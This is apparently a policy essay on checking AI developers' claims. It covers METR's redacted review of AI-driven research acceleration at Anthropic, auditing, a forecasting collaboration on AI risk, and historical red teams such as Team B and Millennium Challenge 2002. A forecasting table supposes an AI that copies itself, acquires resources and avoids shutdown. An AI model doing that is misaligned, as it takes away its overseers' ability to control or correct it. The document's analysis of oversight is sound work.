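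Only a reviewer who had both versions of the report, not just the public one, could have found this fault. An outside reviewer of the sample plan could do the same if one of the two governments let them compare its classified estimate of how often inspectors would find a hidden site with what its ministers had told the legislature.

The correction came nearly three months after the report. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in almost six months.

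### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR published a much larger study on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

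Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. A task with a clear right answer is easier to measure and to train a model on than deciding which experiment to try next.

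The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be explained by Anthropic's earlier figures being understated, or by its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

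Unreleased models made a real difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that the internal scores rule this out. Outsiders had also expected less; Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

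### What a reader can still check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

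Readers can still check how much the benchmark estimate depends on METR's choices, because METR published the alternatives. They can also test the overall finding against Anthropic's own policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets its threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

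Whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how much of the doubling the policy requires to come from AI, and on which earlier rate it uses as the baseline. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate has gone from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.8, which crosses the threshold if most of the doubling has to come from AI, but not if all of it does. For the baseline, METR uses an average over 19 months. If the policy instead means Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch, and that was 10 per cent quicker than the average, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8. Either adjustment is small compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the published evidence can't settle the question.

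Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important conclusion for governments, but outside readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to imply that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

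A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help other laboratories go faster.

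In the same week as METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This was in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This was enough under the policy, which counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and it let Anthropic avoid conceding METR's point about the July models.

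The amendment came five days after METR's report, but the first filing shows that Anthropic was already close to this conclusion. METR could not have compelled the amendment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

### Grading from public documents

A reviewer without access can score every company on the same checklist and publish without anyone's permission. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for describing how it acquires training data, and quotes the passage that earned it. Anyone can look up the passage and dispute the score. But the point is for disclosure, and a reviewer without access can't tell whether the description is complete.

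The same applies to grading safety frameworks. A grader can check whether a framework names a dangerous capability, the safeguard for it and the person who decides. Grading can lead companies to fill gaps in their frameworks, but a company could earn a high mark for a clear threshold and then misjudge whether its models had reached it.

Mowshowitz (2026) faces this limit in *Anthropic Risk Report*, after reading Anthropic's 186-page August report. He is moderately reassured that the company disclosed so many of its own mistakes, provided it isn't leaving out the worst ones.

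| Fault | Reading public documents | Review with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| A framework gives an important duty to nobody | Reviewers can find the gap, but the company may have filled it privately | Reviewers can ask who does it |
| The published argument doesn't support its conclusion | Reviewers can often find this | Reviewers can also check the underlying data |
| The public wording is more reassuring than the private estimate | Reviewers can't find this | Reviewers can find this if they get both versions |
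| Unreleased models are improving faster than released ones | Reviewers learn this after release, if at all | Reviewers can see internal scores |
| The company hides a fact from everyone | Reviewers can't find this | Reviewers find this only if a document or an interview gives it away |

Inside access helps with every fault in the table, but public documents are better for comparing companies. A grader who reads several frameworks may notice that one company lacks a safeguard the others have, a gap that a team inside that company could overlook.

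### Auditors before standards

More companies will soon have outside reviewers. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

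The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", but the two do different jobs. An auditor normally checks whether a company followed a rule, while METR asks whether the company's judgement was right. Anthropic would probably have passed an audit of whether it had published its February risk report, but METR found that the report's evidence wasn't good enough. The scope may also have to differ between companies, since Nvidia mainly makes chips.

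What counts as independence is just as unsettled. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but the other five companies may choose different ones. Even Anthropic's criteria leave difficult cases, such as METR. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million raised over six months in 2026, so METR can manage without a company's money, but it still needs a company's permission to do this work. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks those ties would disqualify them under the rules for accountants.

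In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can work on the methods.

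That objection is strongest against an auditor who gives only a pass or a fail. The January standards could require auditors to publish their reasons and disclose which conclusions rest on redacted evidence. METR already does both with Anthropic. The standards could also give the company a fixed time to reply in public.

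## What happens when opponents test a claim together?

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together, and each side commits to a prediction before seeing the result. By contrast, when METR and Anthropic argued about the speed of AI research, neither had to say beforehand what evidence would change its mind.

### Agreeing on the test first

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as a replacement for the usual exchange of hostile articles. He used it in a dispute with Ralph Hertwig about the conjunction fallacy, which is one reason detailed scenarios persuade people. Hertwig thought the mistake would largely disappear if experimenters asked how many people fit a description, instead of how probable it was, and removed an ambiguity in the word "and". They agreed on experiments with clearer wording, and each stated what he expected. A third psychologist,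 Barbara Mellers, arbitrated, and the three published the results in 2001.

Ordinary scientific disputes can go on for decades. According to Clark (2022), scientists' prior beliefs affect how they judge their own and their colleagues' research, and many choose methods and analyses that favour the conclusion they prefer. Designing a test together takes away much of that freedom to choose and forces opponents to define their terms. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and rigid thinking on 6,181 Americans. "Rigid" can mean many things, so the collaborators settled on measuring how little people changed their beliefs in response to evidence.

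In a debate, each side chooses its own evidence and tries to persuade an audience. A red team is more disciplined, but only the planners' claims can be shown to be wrong, because a critic can find faults without predicting anything. In an adversarial collaboration, the critic can be shown to be wrong too.

### Eight weeks on the risk from AI

The largest attempt to apply the method to AI risk followed a forecasting tournament in 2022. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the case for concern made well.

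The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, tested that suspicion with 22 people in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

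The participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics also had extra reading and sessions with outside experts, so they made more effort than the concerned participants to understand the other side's case.

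Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

Even that small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected.

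Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a closing survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the arguments the other side had given for itself. However, a reader of the report noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

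The two groups agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

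Both sides also accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after people had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

### What would have changed their minds

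The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, events that might happen by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate. For the most promising ones, participants forecast the chance of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it didn't. The table gives group medians for five cruxes, in per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
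|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25 | 25 | 22.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20 | 6 | 32.4 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5 per cent or more | 30 | 28 | 16.7 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| States enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5 | 9 | 21.8 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
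| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10 | 20 | 23.8 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The METR question did most to bring the two sides together. For the median pair, a sceptic at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant at 22.9, the gap would widen to 30.3 points if METR found these abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22 per cent chance of a yes, so the expected gap is

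0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points,

which is about one point, or 5 per cent, less than before. Most of that comes from the concerned participant relaxing when nothing happens.

No question could have been expected to change the sceptics' estimates much more. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to any news that would raise it to 1 per cent.

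Each group would have been most persuaded by experts of its own kind changing their minds. If the groups had learned that the alignment researchers had become less worried, the concerned group's estimate would have fallen to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not have changed.

These conditional forecasts are fragile, as participants spent only about ten minutes on most of them. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to spend an hour on one, about AI causing two disasters of increasing size, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk after such disasters fell from 37 to 17 per cent. The group had first treated the disasters as a sign of much higher risk, but came to see them as a sign of slightly lower risk. The forecasts also do not measure what a policy would achieve. States might enforce a pause only because something frightening had happened, so the 9 per cent in the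 table mixes the effect of the pause with the effect of the circumstances that led to it.

### What has happened since

One of the questions in the table now has an answer, although the study's rules leave the formal ruling to a panel at Open Philanthropy. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the listed problems, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The sceptics had thought such a solution twice as likely as the concerned group had. Both groups' forecasts imply that it should hardly change their estimates of the risk. That is discouraging for planners who expect the next astonishing result to produce agreement on a treaty.

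Another question was whether an AI system would forecast better than a team of superforecasters in 2030. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on its benchmark. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes part of this, pointing out that no forecaster on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market prices supplied with the questions. The METR question runs until the end of 2030.

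Forecasting results so far have not shown which group deserves more trust, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The institute now surveys a much larger group every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) returned to a question the panel was first asked in summer 2025. Repeated surveys can show whether opponents converge as evidence comes in, which eight weeks of discussion could not.

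### Two rival forecasts and a joint statement

Two widely read accounts of the future of AI appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, described superintelligence arriving within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet had. The two camps criticized each other's arguments. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses.

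That July, some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, drafted a statement, and both sides rewrote it until they were satisfied. It appeared in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

The two sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that it might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks and might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. Both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, by which they mean systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Both also say the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

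They also supported several policies together:

- Researchers should work on alignment, and also on controls that hold if alignment fails.
- Nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have legal protection.
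- Governments should build the expertise to follow the industry, and watch for any company making rapid progress in secret.

This is only half an adversarial collaboration because Kapoor and colleagues didn't run a test, though they said they were working on measurements that would show early which of their two futures was happening. A prediction can also be wrong even when opponents agree on it. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to make scientific discoveries independently. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had found the core of a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, with no human input.

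### What a planner can use

A planner can use the statement to find which assumption support for a drastic plan depends on. Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone, because it requires slow feedback from the real world. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems succeed in improving themselves. A planner who wants their support for a compute cap would do better to look for evidence on whether AI systems can improve themselves than to offer more arguments about extinction.

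The two sides would still have to agree in advance on which results would support which view. Both expect partly automated research to go somewhat faster, but not dramatically so. Unless they have agreed on whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic is dramatic, each side can claim it as support for its own view.

The list of shared policies shows which parts of a plan both camps might support despite their disagreement. In the sample plan, declarations (clause 2) and inspections (clause 3) are close to policies on the list, but nothing on it resembles the cap in clause 1. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* makes a similar list differently, by choosing twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios. Policies chosen either way may still be too weak for the worst case.

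People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing greatly about the risk. One participant in the institute's study saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying. A planner should therefore ask opponents which clauses they would accept rather than infer the answer from their forecasts.

### A test for the sample plan

There seems to be no published adversarial collaboration on a complete transition plan. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies, which could give opponents shared goals to start from. A whole treaty is probably too much for one test. Even smaller collaborations are hard work. A commenter on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* recalled that many teams had dropped out of an earlier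 series of adversarial collaborations.

Opponents could manage to test a single disputed claim about the sample plan together. Suppose a supporter says inspectors at a declared site can tell a large training run from ordinary business, and a critic says they mostly can't. The two rent a data centre for twenty trials. Before each trial, an arbiter tosses a coin to decide whether the operator carries out a disguised training run or normal work, and the inspectors then judge which it was. The supporter predicts the inspectors will be right 90 per cent of the time, and the critic predicts 60 per cent.

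The supporter and the critic agree that 16 or more correct answers from the inspectors will count for the supporter. The inspectors will reach 16 about 96 per cent of the time if the supporter's figure is right, and about 5 per cent of the time if the critic's is. Both also write down what they will concede. If the inspectors reach 16, the critic will drop the objection to clause 3. Otherwise, the supporter will agree to add meters that record how much computation the chips perform.

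The loser will most likely say that the trials were unrealistic. A critic who loses will say that a real government would hide its run better than a hired operator, so the critic should choose the operator and approve the disguises. The supporter should choose the inspectors, because a supporter who loses will say that they were poor. The two might still disagree about whether to sign the agreement, since the critic may also doubt that a government would act on what its inspectors found. They would need to test that separately, because trials in a data centre can't show it.

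## How do strategic red teams go wrong?

In an adversarial collaboration, each side can guard against the other's tricks. Most red teams lack that protection because the people who commission the criticism usually also set its rules and decide what to do about it. If those people have a stake in the result, they may end up with a captured red team, whose members, rules or conclusions they control. The usual examples are two American exercises. In 1976, a panel of outsiders known as Team B wrote a rival to the official estimate of Soviet nuclear aims. In 2002, the organisers of a huge wargame refloated a fleet that the red side had just sunk.

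### Team B

Each year the US intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, believed that these estimates understated the Soviet build-up. That August the board's chairman proposed that outsiders analyse the same data in competition with the agencies, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). William Colby, the director of central intelligence, delayed the plan by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate the agencies were then writing. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

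The board helped choose the members of three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes opened the meeting by handing out a letter from a board member, Robert Galvin, that set out the purpose of the experiment. Galvin had sat on the board's committee for evaluating the estimates, so the panel got its instructions from someone who had already judged the estimates inadequate.

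The panel acknowledged in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976, since released by the CIA), that the organisers had "deliberately selected" analysts known to take a more sombre view than the agencies. The panel had twelve weeks to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the estimates implied.

They mainly criticized the agencies for mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as you would in their place. Most American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to deter an attack. The panel argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in every branch of their forces. It warned of a threat that might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

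The panel's weakest reasoning concerned submarines. The agencies thought the Soviet Union had little chance of learning to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. The panel pointed to heavy Soviet spending on ways to detect submarines without sound, and found the lack of any deployed system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed one that the Americans had not recognised.

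The spending was a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the absence was not. Suppose an analyst gives a 30 per cent chance that a hidden system exists, and thinks American intelligence would have found it 40 per cent of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance should fall to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 0.20.

If the Americans had no chance of finding the system, the estimate would stay at 30 per cent rather than rise. The panel made a stronger objection when it said the agencies were too sure of a ten-year forecast, and it asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer.

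### Was Team B right?

The Senate committee reviewed the procedure but declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the objectives panel's outcome. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. The two technical panels did much better, with real give and take on both sides. The board had helped to choose all three panels, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Evidence can settle a technical question more easily than a question about what Soviet leaders wanted. Paul Warnke, a former arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought it should have been obvious that no outside panel could assess objectives independently.

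Two senators defended the panel in separate statements. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that anyone who wants to know why past estimates were misleading will naturally ask people who disagreed with them. According to Malcolm Wallop, the agencies had wrongly said first that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as America, then that it was unlikely to go far beyond the American number, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. He also objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) also defends the panel, arguing that some of the analytical faults it identified still affect American assessments of adversaries.

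If Wallop's account is fair, the agencies had been complacent about numbers for years, but that did not make the panel right about motives. The historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in an encyclopedia article on *Team B*, concluded from the declassified records that virtually all of the panel's criticisms "proved to be wrong". The same article cites a defender who says Russian sources show the panel was right on the key issues. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examines the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy America's in a first strike. It concludes that even if they could have, the Soviet Union would probably have gained nothing politically, because the outcome of an attack would have been too uncertain and the remaining American forces too strong.

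A reader should give little weight to the verdict of a panel chosen for its views. Suppose such a panel would report a greater threat 95 per cent of the time if the threat really was greater, and 90 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Its report should raise an undecided reader's probability that the threat is greater from 50 per cent to about 51. The panel's arguments may still be good, and the charge of mirror-imaging was worth checking regardless of who made it.

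The committee wanted future panels to represent a broad range of opinion. Wallop preferred separate teams, each making the best case it could. His version could work if somebody also appointed a team to argue that the estimates were too alarming. Nobody did in 1976, and the exercise made the agencies look like doves although their analysts held a wide range of views. Somebody then leaked the dispute to the press, which published a garbled version without most of the reasoning.

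### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command ran a three-week wargame to test rapid decisive operations, a doctrine based on the idea that better information would let American forces win quickly. Congress had ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million and combined computer simulations with live manoeuvres. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead the red side. Kernan promised "free play" and said Van Riper could win.

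Van Riper had reason to doubt it. Micah Zenko reports in *Millennium Challenge* (2015) that in the previous year's exercise, the controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander had never known where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas.

This time Van Riper concluded that the Americans meant to attack, so he struck first. He had sent his most sensitive orders by courier and used signal lights to direct aircraft, which left the Americans few messages to intercept. His force launched missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats loaded with explosives. It sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

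Kernan had live troops waiting for the next phase, an invasion, so he had the fleet refloated. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that the controllers let only four losses stand, none of them a major warship. They had worked backwards from the number of ships the Americans needed to continue. Over the following days they also:

- forbade his force to fire at American troop transports, and made it expose its air defences;
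- ruled out chemical weapons, which he considered his most important advantage;
- let the Americans start fights at night but not his side;
- ordered the defenders of two islands to surrender, because the Americans lacked the strength to attack all four;
- scripted the red commander's whereabouts each day until his planned death, because the Americans couldn't find him.

Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser.

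### What the organisers said

Kernan and his experiment director, Major General Dean Cash, replied at a September briefing, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said the experiment involved real troops and a timetable. He had the transport aircraft for 36 hours, so he could not wait for simulated poison to clear. The live ships had to keep to permitted sea lanes, and the computers had placed the simulated fleet alongside them, much closer to shore than the navy would normally fight. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been shooting at civilian traffic.

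This is a good reason not to take the figure of 19 ships literally, though Van Riper's report partly answers the objection. After somebody discovered that the model had stopped American ships from shooting down missiles fired by aircraft, a retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles and found that the fleet would have lost only one ship fewer. His recalculation did not correct for the ships being too close to shore. A more reliable finding came from Cash, who said that the intelligence process being tested had failed to warn the American staff of a strike he knew was coming.

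Refloating the fleet was defensible too, since thousands of people had travelled to practise an invasion. But the organisers could not then treat the second game as a test of the doctrine. They should have kept the first result and announced a separate training run. Kernan denied having fixed the outcome in advance. But his command conceded in its final report that red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and it kept that report from the public for about a decade.

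The command did learn something. Zenko writes that officials declared all eleven major concepts validated, but at the September briefing Kernan told reporters that a central one was not ready. B. B. Bell, the general who lost his fleet to Van Riper's attack, praised the attack and later set up at least 20 red teams of his own.

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers and never heard back. Kernan told reporters that much of it would eventually be releasable. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), the Pentagon released part of it eleven years after Nate Jones, a researcher at the Archive, requested it, and only after five agencies had reviewed it. Van Riper told Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, that the Pentagon could have released it with the same deletions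 the next day.

Rigging a game can do more harm than producing a misleading report. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) recalls that several Japanese carriers sank in a Japanese game before the Battle of Midway. The umpires cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend the officers who had planned the battle. Japan then lost carriers in the actual battle.

### The CIA's Red Cell

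The CIA has a red team with a much better reputation. Colby proposed a standing devil's advocate after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but the proposal never led to a decision, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. George Tenet, a later director, created the Red Cell the day after the 11 September 2001 attacks. In an account reposted by Isegoria, he told its founders, "Tell me things others don't". A former member told WORLD, in *Red Cell insider*, that Tenet wanted the agency's "loose cannons" and "wild thinkers". Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that the unit began with terrorism and later covered most subjects.

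The Red Cell's members are mostly CIA analysts, so they are formally less independent than Team B's were. But they choose their own subjects and don't need other departments to approve what they write. Nobody has assigned them a conclusion, and their papers supplement the agency's main analysis rather than compete with it. These freedoms may matter more than the formal independence that the Ministry of Defence's handbook recommends.

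In *Red Team*, a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko says that the CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries he interviewed all loved the unit. This is evidence that powerful people read its work, but they could enjoy a provocative paper without acting on it.

Zenko studied red teams for five years and conducted more than 200 interviews. His most important rule is that a senior leader must care about the team, or it will get neither access nor money. Team B complicates that rule. Its sponsors cared a great deal, which got it access to secret data, but they also had a conclusion in mind.

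### Five kinds of failure

Choosing members for the conclusion they are expected to reach is the easiest failure to spot, if the member list is public. Changing the rules of the game is harder for outsiders to detect, because the organisers may describe only the version that their plan survived.

Planners can also ignore a good red team. Zenko describes companies that hire hackers to break into their networks and then dismiss the results. A common excuse is that no real attacker would be so skilled. Hackers at the National Security Agency counter this excuse by attacking with software bought on the open web and keeping screenshots as proof. Kernan similarly told Van Riper that he was "playing out of character". The complaint was weak because the red side had to justify every capability before the game began.

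Sometimes the sponsor stages the criticism to justify a decision already made. Senator Gary Hart thought this had happened in 1976, and called the exercise "camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. His colleagues on the committee did not go that far, and considered the idea of an outside review legitimate. Outsiders can't know a sponsor's motives, but they can ask beforehand which finding would change the decision, because an exercise that can't change it is only for show.

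Finally, critics may share the planners' assumptions. The Senate committee found that both Team B and the agencies thought about power too much in terms of weapons, and paid too little attention to the rest of the world. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers were mirror-imaging, as Team B had accused the agencies of doing. They assumed that once the Americans had bombed red's communications centres, red's officers would switch to mobile and satellite phones, and they kept assuming this until somebody briefed them in detail on Van Riper's methods.

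Anyone who commissions a red team can prevent much of this by settling five questions before it starts. The table applies them to a government that wants to test the sample plan.

| Question | What could go wrong | A rule for the sample plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the critics and sets the rules? | The sponsor picks people for their conclusion, or changes the rules midway | A supporter and an opponent each name half the team, and both must approve any change of rules |
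| Who pays? | The sponsor cuts off a team that finds a serious fault | The legislature provides the whole budget before work starts |
| Who sees the evidence? | Officials dismiss the findings as uninformed | The team sees classified estimates of how often inspectors would find a hidden site |
| Who publishes? | The sponsor buries the report, or leaks the convenient part | The team publishes within 90 days and lists the subjects that officials made it leave out |
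| Who must respond? | Officials praise the report and do nothing | A named minister accepts or rejects each finding in writing |

These rules would not expose an assumption that supporters and opponents share. Both might assume, for example, that only two states matter. So the team should include somebody from outside the argument, such as an official from a third country that could host a secret data centre.

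### Who controls the AI exercises?

ControlAI helped to organise a contest for criticism of its own plan, which few campaign groups do. But a sponsor that also helps to judge the entries may prefer those that point out faults it can easily fix. It would be safer to have people with no stake in the plan judge the entries, and to publish every entry.

The AI Futures Project and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising run games they designed themselves. The main danger is that the designers, umpires and many of the players already agree that very capable AI is coming soon and could be catastrophic. Nobody has shown that either group bent the rules to protect a favourite idea. To counter this shared view, the organisers could easily let a critic, such as Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, write the opening scenario and umpire a few games.

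The AI companies' private rehearsals do worst on the five questions. As far as outsiders know, each company chooses the players, pays for the exercise, holds all the evidence and decides what to publish, and none has published anything so far. They have a fair reason to keep some details private, since a full account of how an attack succeeded could help somebody repeat it. But they could safely publish a page on each exercise listing what they tested, what failed and who is responsible for fixing it.

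## Can language models criticise a plan or play its adversaries?

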